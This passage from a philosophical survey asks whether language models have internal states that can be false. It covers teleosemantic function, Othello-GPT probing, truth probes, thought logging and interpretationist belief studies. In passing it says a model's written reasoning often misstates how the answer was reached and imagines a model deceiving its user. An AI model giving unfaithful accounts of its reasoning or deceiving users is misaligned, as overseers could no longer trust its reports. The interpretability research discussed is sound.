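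Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument depends on what training selects states for. Imagine a world in which most people credit the wrong mathematician. The words "The man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete was" occur 100 times in a model's training text. The next word is "Peano" 90 times and "Gödel" ten times (each name is one token, for simplicity). When the model processes this phrase, a certain state gives "Peano" a probability of 0.9 and "Gödel" 0.1. The average loss over the 100 passages is

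0.9 × −ln(0.9) + 0.1 × −ln(0.1) ≈ 0.33.

If the state had given "Gödel" 0.9 and "Peano" 0.1, the average loss would have been

0.9 × −ln(0.1) + 0.1 × −ln(0.9) ≈ 2.08.

So pre-training strongly favours the state that makes the false sentence likely. When the model then outputs "Peano", we can describe what happened in two ways. If the function of the state is to predict the next word, it has succeeded, because it did what earlier adjustments of the weights selected it to do. If its function is to track who proved the theorem, it has failed, and the model contains an error about a historical fact. The possible cases are as follows:

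| Next word in the text | Word that the state makes likely | If the function is to predict the text | If the function is to track who proved the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peano | Peano | success | error |
| Peano | Gödel | error | success |
| Gödel | Gödel | success | success |
| Gödel | Peano | error | error |

The readings differ only where the text is wrong. In the second row, the state counts as an error because it makes the right answer likely. Where the text is accurate, a model that succeeds at one task also succeeds at the other, so a model that learned only from accurate text would be like a frog in a pond where every small, dark, moving thing is a fly.

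There is little reason to say that the state in this example tracks the fact, since it was never right about it. But teleosemanticists can also look at the mechanism that produced the state. On Millikan's view, someone's ability to recognise Paul gets its function from a general mechanism for learning faces. Similarly, a model may have a general mechanism for storing who did what. If that mechanism developed because what it stored was mostly true, its state about the theorem could be false even though that state had never helped by being true. In the same way, Luke's ability to learn from what he reads has helped him, although his belief about Peano never did.

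However, the mechanism's function might equally be to store what people write. During pre-training, a true fact lowers the loss only when someone has written it down. Facts therefore contribute to the model's success only through what people write, and a theorist can say that the mechanism's function is to store either one, just as a theorist can choose among the effects of the antelope's gene. The board game is an easier case because the position can always be worked out correctly from a record of legal moves. It doesn't settle the case of Peano, because people can write false things about him.

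Fine-tuning may break the tie, depending on who rates the answers. If the raters look the theorem up and reward "Gödel", a state that makes the model more likely to answer "Gödel" survives because it matches the fact. If the model later answers "Peano" to an unusually worded question, that looks like an error. But if the raters share the popular opinion, they will reward "Peano", and the surviving state will match their opinion instead. Raters reward the answers they judge to be accurate, so the truth makes a difference only when it affects their judgement.

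Wojciech Kryszak raises a related worry in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary. He points out that people also tune simple control devices, such as oven temperature controllers, until the devices guide behaviour successfully. For both these devices and language models, people decide what counts as success. One reply is that the controller may represent temperature in some minimal way, which several theories of content would allow. The worry that the standard comes from human judges is harder to answer, because the judges can be wrong.

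This objection applies less to training that rewards results, because whether a program runs or a robot arm lifts a cup doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If training selects a state because it helps the arm find the cup, there is a good case that the state is about where the cup is. We could make only a weaker case that a state is about Peano if training selected it because of human ratings.

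The current date is a special problem because the right answer changes after training ends, while the weights stay fixed, so nothing stored in them can track the current year. At most, training might have given Gemini 3 the function of working out the date from its prompt. If so, it failed at that function when Karpathy supplied news articles from 2025 and it still produced "2024". If its function was only to continue text as its training text would have continued, it may have performed perfectly.

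### Referential profiles and a test

The physicist Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that both routes make reference too simple, because they treat it as a link between a single word and a single thing. He proposes that we refer through "referential profiles". A profile is a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction, through which a word or a whole discourse comes to refer to something. Because we can't inspect another person's private link to Paris, we judge that she is referring to it when she answers questions about it, distinguishes it from other places and accepts correction.

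Rhee accepts that a chain of use connects a name to its bearer, but he thinks this doesn't fully explain how a model uses the name. "Paris" has one history that leads to the French capital and another that leads to a town in Texas, and a model has to continue the text correctly in each context. According to Rhee, people's dealings with things leave patterns in language, and training converts these patterns into numerical relations among a model's weights and activations. The resulting profile lacks the perceptions and memories that a person would have. He concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language and differs from the human kind.

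This account usefully explains how a model could distinguish two cities. It can't replace the history of the name, though, because Luke's whole profile for Peano fits Gödel better. It is also compatible with either function, since a profile in which Peano proved the theorem could be an inaccurate record of Peano or an accurate record of what people write about him.

To choose between these we need cases where text and fact diverge. Suppose a model has to continue both a pub quiz, whose author would write "Peano", and a history of logic, whose author would write "Gödel". If one state simply changes with the kind of writer, it seems to be tracking what writers say. If instead a state linking the theorem with Gödel stays the same in both, while some other part of the model adjusts the output to suit the quiz, that would favour the tracking of facts. (A model that has to predict both kinds of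 text might well do best with such a division.)

Even then, the constant state might only be tracking what historians write. As long as historians are right, it would behave the same way whether it tracked their writing or the facts. We would also have to know what happened in training when the most authoritative text, or the raters, had the facts wrong. If training always strengthened the state for agreeing with them, we have no more reason to think it is about the theorem than about their opinions. We have much better reason to think it is about the theorem if it often survived training because something went well in the world that would have gone badly had the state been false. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states might have contents that match no human concept. A state could then be wrong about something other than who proved the theorem or what people say.

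What uses the state also matters. In a chatbot that only exchanges text, the rest of the network uses it to produce the next word, and a popular falsehood can serve that purpose. In a system that also buys train tickets, later steps may rely on a state about when the train leaves. If training has selected such states because the system's users caught their trains, a state that puts the departure an hour too late fails at its function, even if every timetable in the training text had the same mistake.

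## Whether a language model has internal states that can be false

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models don't always work like look-up tables, which list inputs with an output beside each. If a model were only a look-up table, its output could be false in the way that an entry in a phrase book can, but it would have no internal state between the question and the answer that could represent the year, or Peano, wrongly. A look-up table is no help with an input that isn't on its list, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 13. So Yetman looks for models that do well on inputs they can't have stored.

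### The board inside Othello-GPT

His main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues built in 2023. In Othello, two players put black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li and colleagues trained the network on millions of games written as lists of squares, without the rules or any picture of a board. At its best, it continued games with a legal move 99.99% of the time. They then trained it again without a quarter of the tree of possible games and tested it on all kinds of games. It still scored 99.98%, although a table of memorised games would have lacked many of the test games.

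Yetman also cites a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired codes and names at random. They also rotated the whole colour space, which kept the distances between colours the same but created new pairings that the model could hardly have memorised. It scored 36% on this version.

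Someone who favours look-up can let similar inputs share an entry. A translation program that has "kitten" on its list might then give *chaton* for "kitty" too, because the spellings overlap. Yetman replies that a program can sort a new word by its features only if it has stored those features, which is already a kind of representation. That seems right, though a program that stores pairs of letters doesn't yet represent anything about cats.

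Yetman himself points out that good results don't show what is inside a system. He imagines Maha, who has to collect her children from school on the way home by a route she has never taken. If she gets there, she may have used a map or just kept turning right until she came to the school.

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some property from a network's activations. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Li and colleagues used probes to detect from Othello-GPT's activations whether there was a black disc on a particular square, such as e4. When they altered the activations to match a white disc on that square, the network's moves fitted the altered board better than the real one.

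Suppose it is Black's turn, with black discs on d4 and e4 and nothing on f4. Black can't capture anything along that row by playing f4. If the disc on e4 were white, Black could trap it, and f4 would be legal. A network that starts to favour f4 after the alteration is responding to a position that doesn't exist in this game. The list of moves in its input hasn't changed and still implies a black disc on e4, so the error comes from a state inside the network. The 2024 calendar on the office wall has no state behind its printed date that could be altered in this way.

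### Harding's test for misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of a network's input:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property, so a probe can predict the property from it.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
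- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, present an input as having a property that it lacks.

She then turns each criterion into an experiment. To test for use, a researcher erases the information and leaves everything else alone. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about whether the subject is singular brings both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" at 99%, the erasure has probably disturbed something else.

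Harding's example of misrepresentation is a made-up mistake by BERT, an early language model, which labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that a state in BERT presents "waltzes" as a verb. To check this, a researcher alters the activations so that they present "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the explanation was right. In general:

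A state misrepresents a property of an input if correcting only that state improves the output in the way we would expect.

This is hard because nobody knows how the rest of a network uses a given state. Harding uses several successful probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network, and counts a state as corrected when all their outputs move towards the right label. The same activations also carry information about many properties, so a researcher can only approximately change one while keeping the others fixed. The evidence for a misrepresentation is therefore always a matter of degree.

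The altered state in Othello-GPT should pass this test easily, since changing the disc on e4 back to black would make the moves fit the game again. The experimenters caused the error, but that doesn't seem to matter much. If a surgeon made Anna see Paul by stimulating her brain, she would still be wrong about who was there. It would be more interesting to apply the test to the one move in 10,000 that Othello-GPT gets wrong without interference. If correcting its internal board led it to produce a legal move instead, the network would have misrepresented the position by itself.

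Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his own conditions because he doesn't think it explains failure by itself. Someone with a perfect map of Toronto will get lost if he always holds it upside down. And a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly is good enough for a driver who stays on the highways. The second case is also a problem for Harding's test. Correcting the side streets wouldn't improve that driver's route, so the test wouldn't detect the errors. People also have many false beliefs that never affect what they do.

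The test also depends on what counts as a better output. In the imagined world where most writers credit Peano with Gödel's theorem, correcting the model's state would make its answers more accurate but its predictions of the text worse. Harding specifies the task and sets aside the question of what connects a model's states to the world. So her test shows whether a state is wrong relative to a task, and theories of function would have to say which task is relevant.

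### What makes a state a belief

A frog's detector may misrepresent a pellet without the frog having any beliefs, so a belief must involve something more. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for something like a tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to determine what to write.

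Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work on it. To find out whether Anna believes the man is Paul, we could offer her a choice between a pound if he is and a pound if he isn't, and see which she takes. A language model can't receive the pound and may not want it. But researchers can read all of a model's activations, change any of them, and restart the model from the same state as often as they like, which nobody can do with Anna.

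Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the tags are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the tags respect logic and don't depend on wording. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" has the tag "true", so does "the dog is to the left of the cup". There are also tags for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
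- **Uniformity:** one way of reading the tags works for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the tags when it produces text, so it generally does worse if someone changes true ones to false.

Accuracy is an odd condition to set if we want to find false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it partly by comparison with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start with simple matters such as whether it is raining, assuming the speaker is right about them, and leave monetary policy until later. They also think true beliefs would explain a model's success. They considered requiring only that the tags be reasonable given the training text, which would allow for a model trained only on falsehoods. They decided that reasonableness was too hard to test, though they accept that it might suit models trained on specially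 written text. They plan to find a method that works for true beliefs and then use it to look for false ones.

The uniformity requirement is mainly for our convenience, as its proponents say. If a model tracked the truth in a different way for each subject, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't find them all with one method.

Othello-GPT's internal board does well on accuracy and use, and it meets uniformity trivially because the system deals with only one subject. It falls short on coherence, because the experiments don't show that the network has a state for "either e4 is white or f4 is empty", and nobody can put the same question to it in different words. Chalmers is willing to say that the network has attitudes to propositions about the board, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. It seems fair to say that the altered network misrepresents a position in a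 game, but calling this a false belief would go beyond the evidence.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe tries to find Herrmann and Levinstein's tags. It takes the activations that a model computes while processing a sentence and gives the probability that the sentence is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The value of p is 0.5 when the weighted sum s is zero, close to 1 when s is large and positive, and close to 0 when s is large and negative.

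A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the probe's weights are 2 and −1, and b is −0.5.

| Sentence | a₁ | a₂ | s | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Penguins can fly | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.86 |

To train the probe, researchers label many sentences as true or false and adjust its weights to lower the loss, which is −ln(p) for a true sentence and −ln(1 − p) for a false one. The sentence about Paris has a loss of about 0.13 and the one about penguins about 0.20. The researchers then test the probe on sentences it was not trained on.

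Probes are usually this simple because, as Yetman explains, a very powerful probe might compute the answer from information that the model itself can't use. Similarly, an adult's success in following the clues in a treasure hunt doesn't show that a child could have followed them. Even a simple probe may find information that the model never uses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat whose brain carries easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls, even though that information doesn't affect the rat's search for food.

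In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that could distinguish true from false statements with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann tried probes on LLaMA, an early model with 30 billion weights, and the probes classified between 72% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the set. But these sets had sentences like "Penguins can fly" and no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. It fell even when they had included other negated sentences in the training.

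It isn't clear what the probes had been detecting. For example, a probe that responded to whether the words of a sentence usually go together would label both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as false, and be wrong about the second, because "penguins" and "fly" don't usually go together.

Marks and Tegmark, also in 2023, looked for probes that would work across logical combinations. Herrmann and Levinstein count these results as weak evidence against uniformity, because the combination of activations that separated truth from falsehood seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark considered, among other explanations, that models might represent the truth of various types of statement without having a single feature for truth. But unlike Levinstein and Herrmann in their negation test, Marks and Tegmark also altered the activations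 that supposedly marked a statement as true, to see whether the model would then be worse at saying which statements were true.

These experiments used models much weaker than those of 2026, so the failures are poor evidence about what later models contain. Yetman (2025) still defends probes, citing recent evidence that they are comparatively reliable. He accepts that a probe may have found some other feature that correlates with truth. But he points out that cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns on the retina and still carry information about objects, which the brain then uses. A model's internal state could likewise carry information about truth while responding directly to something else.

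This is less comforting when we are looking for false beliefs. A feature that usually goes with truth is a good guide in most cases, but it may be a poor guide to whether the sentence about Peano is true.

### False beliefs as noise

Because the researchers label sentences by whether they are true, training counts a model's false belief as the probe's mistake. Suppose the model in the example really has tags, the probe reads them correctly, and the model's tag for the sentence about Peano is "true". The researchers know that Gödel proved the theorem, so they label the sentence false. The probe's loss on it is −ln(1 − 0.86), or about 2, far more than on the other two sentences. Training therefore pushes the probe towards answering "false", although "true" was an accurate reading of the model.

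Choosing the probe that best matches the truth can lead researchers to the wrong one. Suppose a model internally tags each of 1,000 sentences as true or false and gets 950 right. A probe that reads the tags perfectly will score 95% against the correct labels. Another probe, which reads an unrelated feature that happens to match the truth for 970 sentences, will score 97%, so researchers will prefer it. A probe that scored 100% couldn't be reading the tags accurately, because 50 of them are wrong.

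The obvious remedy is to train the probe only on sentences that the model surely has right, such as those about Paris and penguins, and then try it on the doubtful ones. Herrmann and Levinstein propose roughly this. It depends on uniformity, since a probe that works on sentences about capitals may not work on sentences about logicians. It also faces a version of the disjunction problem because, as they note, every settled truth we could use for training is also something that most Westerners believe or that the scientific community accepts. If the probe then gives "true" for the sentence about Peano, the model may have a false belief, or the probe may have learned to detect what people commonly say. We can't tell which from the easy sentences, since truth and common opinion agree on them.

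*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about research into the internal workings of neural networks, raises the same problem for any method that relies on correlation. One speaker proposes the teleosemantic remedy, which is to ask what training selected a state for. A commenter prefers to ask what the state leads the system to predict. Suppose a state that usually occurs when the system sees a horse occurs when it sees a cow at night. If the state leads the system to expect a horse when somebody turns on a torch, and the light shows a cow, the system was wrong. The commenter's remedy is easier to carry out, but a language model mostly predicts text, and the next sentence may repeat the mistake instead of exposing it.

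Another approach doesn't use labels. Burns and colleagues, in 2022, looked for a probe whose answers were coherent, so that it wouldn't give a high probability to both a sentence and its negation. We can know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without knowing which. Because training doesn't use the truth, the model's false beliefs no longer count as noise. But coherence is too easy to achieve. What most Westerners believe is roughly coherent, and so is what would be true in some imaginary world. For a sentence and its negation, a probe with all its answers reversed is also just as coherent as the original. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, was unreliable with negated sentences.

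Researchers can also alter a suspected tag and see how the model's behaviour changes, as with Othello-GPT. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a shopper who wants to save money and asks a model whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. Suppose researchers push the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", and the model then recommends the $75 one, saying it is cheaper. That would be good evidence that the state had functioned as a belief. If the model already had a false belief, researchers would instead correct the tag and see whether the advice improved.

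For most sentences, it is much harder to say what should change. A model trying to deceive its user would also do better with true beliefs, but its output would look quite different from an honest model's. And if a tag for "Peano proved it" led only to more sentences about Peano, changing the tag wouldn't show whether it marked truth or what people write.

### Chalmers on reading a system's thoughts

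Chalmers has a more ambitious aim, which he calls propositional interpretability. He wants researchers to work out from a system's mechanisms which propositions it believes, wants or merely supposes. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" would be active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". A list of propositions isn't enough either, because it leaves out the system's attitude to each one. The concept of the year 2024 might be active in Gemini 3 whether it judged that the year was 2024, supposed this for the sake of argument, or processed Karpathy's claim that 2024 was over.

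Chalmers takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl if we knew every physical fact about him. For an artificial network, researchers would start from its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers proposes that they build a "thought logging" system to keep a running record. During a chess game, it might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with confidence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

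A log like this would be a better tool for studying error than a truth probe. A truth probe's training does not separate what the system judges from what is true, whereas the log would record the judgement, which we could then compare with the world. But nobody has built such a log. The nearest thing Chalmers describes is a 2024 experiment by Feng and colleagues, who combined probes for names and countries with another that detects which name goes with which country. Together, these probes could read from a model's activations that Greg lives in Italy. If the text had stated that he lived in France, and the model then answered questions as if he lived in Italy, there would be a strong case that it had misrepresented the text. The method works only for kinds of proposition that researchers have chosen beforehand.

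Other methods have different limitations. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, can find concepts that nobody specified in advance, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but they are much less suited to finding whole propositions. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it is often an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

Chalmers also distinguishes judgements that are active at a particular moment from standing beliefs, such as Anna's belief that Paris is in France, which she has even when she is asleep. In a network, active judgements would be in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights. A truth probe that reads activations can find at most the active judgements. If Gemini 3 judged that it was 2024 while Karpathy was arguing with it, such a probe might in principle have detected that judgement, but it would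 not have shown whether the model also had a standing belief about the date.

To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows a log to record "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. A faulty thermostat that represents a 70-degree room as being at 60 degrees would be wrong in this thin sense. Someone could accept everything in such a log and still deny that language models have beliefs.

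They might also disagree about what to write in it. Chalmers thinks most theories of content appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both, but that none is close to complete. Until there is a better theory, researchers who found the right state in Gemini 3 might still not know whether to record "it is 2024" or "the text will say 2024". Chalmers calls whether a model's attitudes are about words or the world a "tricky" question, though he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world outside the text.

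## The view that belief is what best explains behaviour, and its tests

Some philosophers think we can say whether Gemini 3 was wrong about the year without finding the right state inside it. According to interpretationism, a system has whichever beliefs best explain and predict its behaviour. We work out other people's beliefs this way. A bystander who sees Anna wave and hears her call "Paul!" concludes, without examining her brain, that she takes the man for Paul. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites William Child's distinction between two versions of the view. The stronger version holds that having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it, while the weaker holds only that a system has a belief if and only if it is interpretable as having it.

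### Dennett's strategy and Davidson's interpreter

Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. An engineer could calculate it from the circuits, and a programmer from the rules in the program. The person playing against it usually asks instead what a player who wanted to win would do on noticing that a bishop threatened their queen. Dennett calls this third method the intentional stance. In "True Believers" (1981), he says that to take it, we work out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett counts the thing as a believer if this works reliably for a wide range of its behaviour.

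This procedure starts by attributing true beliefs, since a creature normally ought to believe what its surroundings show it. The interpreter adds a false belief where something has misled the creature. Anna is some way off and the man looks like Paul, so she can reasonably think he is Paul. The interpreter attributes that belief to her and predicts that she will wave.

Donald Davidson reached a similar view by asking how we could understand a speaker whose language nobody has translated. Suppose the speaker says the same sentence whenever it rains. We can take it to mean "it's raining" only if we assume that he usually notices the rain. If he might be wrong about the weather most of the time, the sentence could mean almost anything. Davidson concluded that we could never discover that someone was mostly wrong, because the more mistakes we attribute to him, the less reason we have to think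 we've understood him.

Davidson thinks this is true of belief itself and not only of our methods. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he discusses the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. We identify the earth partly as one of several large, cool, solid bodies that circle a hot star. Davidson asks whether we could be certain that someone who believed none of this was thinking about the earth. On his view, a false belief about something needs a background of true beliefs, or it isn't about that thing at all.

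This seems too strong as a rule about each topic. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano was false, yet it was still a belief about Peano. The rule is more plausible if it covers all of a person's beliefs taken together, and Luke has many true ones, such as that logicians are people and that theorems need proofs.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, scoring a model's belief in a fact by whether the model also gets neighbouring facts right. A model that correctly names Gödel as the author of the theorem but gives the wrong century and subject would score badly. Davidson would presumably want a similar background of correct answers before he counted a wrong one as an error about Gödel.

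### An answer to Plato

Socrates' dilemma treats knowing Paul as a single inner contact that is either present or absent. An interpretationist replies that Anna doesn't need such a contact, because she believes the man is Paul in virtue of a large pattern in what she does and would do. She waves at the man by the ticket machines and not at his twin on the next platform, so her belief is about that man. She calls out Paul's name, and tomorrow she will ask Paul why he ignored her, so she takes the man to be Paul. She can do all this while knowing only some things about each man.

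The approach also works for the man who thinks that five and seven make eleven. Socrates restates this as the belief that twelve is eleven, but someone who believed that would accept a box of eleven eggs as a dozen, and the man won't. The belief that five and seven make eleven predicts his behaviour much better, so that is what he believes.

Prokopaki's man knows the sum but says "eleven" on a bad afternoon. The interpretationist looks at what he does next. If he gives the right change a minute later, he probably made a slip. If he gives too little and argues about it, he had a false belief, at least for a while. We can use this test to decide when to attribute the error, but it doesn't explain why a man who knew better made it.

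### Thermometers and observers

A common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs to too many things. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it's colder than that. *AI Wellbeing* gives Dennett's reply, which is that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict it just as well without mentioning belief, whereas we have no practical way to predict Anna's behaviour without attributing beliefs to her.

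In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a harder case, a machine that holds a sensible conversation only because someone has stored a reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. An interpreter who saw only the replies would credit it with beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald note that interpretationism requires no particular kind of internal state, so it can't easily exclude such a machine. One answer is that the machine would have to store far more replies than there are atoms in the universe. That makes the case irrelevant in practice, but many people will still feel that what goes on inside a system matters to whether it believes anything.

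Others object that interpretationism makes belief depend on observers. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) describes users who become convinced that a new being, often with a name such as "Aura", has emerged from their conversations with a chatbot and has beliefs and projects of its own. It would be absurd if their conviction made this true, but interpretationism doesn't imply that it does. On this view, whether the system has those beliefs depends on whether attributing them would successfully predict its behaviour, and an enthusiastic user can be wrong about that.

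Dennett gives the example of Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss a pattern if they didn't see that many different movements, such as making a phone call or typing a message, would have placed the same order. The pattern is there whether or not anybody notices it. Dennett accepts, however, that two interpretations may sometimes predict equally well, and that there is then no further fact about which is right.

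In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models", Chalmers avoids the dispute by saying that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists think a quasi-belief is simply a belief. Everyone else can use the term without deciding whether a language model has real beliefs.

### What ChatGPT believes and wants

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). On their formulation, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *AI Wellbeing* similarly argues that language agents, programs that give a model a memory and a way to carry out plans, have beliefs and desires on every viable interpretationist theory.

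This definition attributes belief and desire together because no single action reveals either. Suppose a model recommends testing a patient for kidney disease. It may have a high degree of belief that the patient is ill, or a low one and a strong preference for avoiding missed cases. To tell these explanations apart, we have to ask about the same patient many times while varying the stakes.

### One number behind sixteen answers

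Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, where players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and must say which of two conditions produced the higher result.

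The model answers 16 questions about each case. Three ask how likely something is, for instance that the patient has the disease, and the model has to answer with a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 ask for a decision. One asks whether to screen the patient. Four set a rule that the model should screen him if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%. Four offer bets, and four specify how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to test a healthy one. The bets and the specified harms imply the same four thresholds as the rules. For example, if p is the probability that the patient is ill, a bet that wins two points if he is and loses one if he isn't is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, which means p is above one third.

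Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind the 16 answers lies one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they assumed:

logit Pr(act) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and b is positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. The constants a and b vary with the model and the question. Take a model with a = 1.4 and b = 2 for the bet just described, and suppose z = 0.3:

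logit(0.3) = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.847

logit Pr(act) = 1.4 + 2 × (−0.847) ≈ −0.29

Pr(act) = 1 / (1 + e^0.29) ≈ 0.43

So it takes the bet 43% of the time, though at z = 0.3 it ought to decline. The model is equally likely to accept or decline where logit(z) = −a/b, which here is at z ≈ 0.33. A second model with a = 7 and b = 10 switches at the same point, but much more sharply. (The constants are invented, but the formula is the one in the study.)

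| z | Takes the bet if a = 1.4, b = 2 | Takes the bet if a = 7, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 90% | over 99.9% |

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The most capable models also came close to acting on a sharp threshold, like the second model in the table.

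A theory with a hidden number might fit almost anything if it had enough freedom, so it matters that this one passed two further tests. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made no detectable difference to the predictions. For the best models, the predictions also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and two ways of stating the stakes, then applied it to the third domain and the third way of stating them.

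When the best models were asked for a probability, that one number had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. The probabilities weak models gave were much less predictive.

Weak models also responded to how a question stated the stakes. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder don't call the difference irrational, since a dislike of risk could explain it. They think weaker models may still have degrees of belief, but not ones that work exactly like probabilities.

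The probability a model states also depends on the reasoning it happens to write first. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each domain, had two of the models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. The piece of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in answers to the same case. A model may therefore have different degrees of belief in different conversations, which makes it harder to say which entity the belief belongs to.

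This method is better suited than a truth probe to studying error, because it is designed to predict what the model will do and never penalises a belief for being false. Suppose a patient is healthy and z is 0.97. The model then gives him a high probability of disease, recommends screening him and takes the bets. An interpretationist would say the model is wrong about him. If z is 0.3, there is no belief to call false, because 0.3 is a reasonable degree of belief to have about many people who turn out to be healthy.

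The results are less decisive on whether to call z a belief at all. A hospital could write a simple program that computes a kidney risk score from age, weight and blood pressure and compares it with whatever threshold it receives. One number would predict all its decisions perfectly, but nobody needs to credit it with beliefs, because the scoring rule explains everything it does. The program couldn't play Werewolf, and no similar rule would let us predict a language model's behaviour in all three domains. Dennett's reply about thermostats therefore seems to support crediting the language model with beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

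The 16 answers might also look much the same whether z tracked the patient's illness or what a doctor would write about him.

### Incoherent probabilities

Goldstein and Lederman's definition assumes that the system is rational, but several studies suggest that models' probabilities are not. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether models follow three simple rules. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1, a more specific claim can't be more probable than a more general one that it implies, and an event must have the same probability however it is described. Models often broke all three when the questions came in different conversations, though the stronger models mostly followed them within a single conversation.

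The same paper tested how models learn from experiments. After each result, a model should update its probabilities by Bayes' theorem, which gives the correct new probability from the old one and the evidence. Without written reasoning, the models diverged from the correct probabilities after only a few experiments. An ideal reasoner eventually gave the true hypothesis a probability more than 30 percentage points higher than any model's average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) discusses an earlier analysis in which Falck and colleagues found that models break a condition that Bayesian learners must meet. Roughly, your forecast now should equal the average of the forecasts you expect to make later, because if you expect to become more confident, you should be more confident already. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025)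 cites earlier evidence that larger models break such rules less often than smaller ones.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions in four diagnostic tasks. They counted a stated probability as the belief behind a decision only if it summed up everything relevant that the model used, and if a higher probability made the matching diagnosis more likely. To test the first requirement, they tried to predict the patient's real condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's decision together. If adding the decision improves the prediction, the model had information that its stated probability left out.

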